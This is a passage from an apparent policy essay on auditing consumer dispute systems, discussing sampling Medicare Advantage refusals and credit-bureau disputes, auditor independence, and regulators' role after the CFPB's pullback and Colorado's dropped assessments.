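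Audits can measure mistakes that nobody disputes, as the US health department's inspector general did by checking a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals. With a large enough sample, an auditor could also compare neighbourhoods to see whether some people are less likely to dispute a real mistake, which the CFPB's study couldn't show.

For this to work, companies would have to record what each person disputed, what the company decided and why, and give auditors those records along with a random sample of undisputed cases. A three-digit code like the ones credit bureaus use would leave out most of the useful detail. The auditor should also report to the regulator, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

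Individual rights also need a regulator. Two of the three credit bureaus granted far less relief after the CFPB pulled back, although the law on disputes had not changed. Colorado has kept most individual rights but dropped the yearly assessments it had planned, so its attorney general will have complaints but no routine tests to compare them with.
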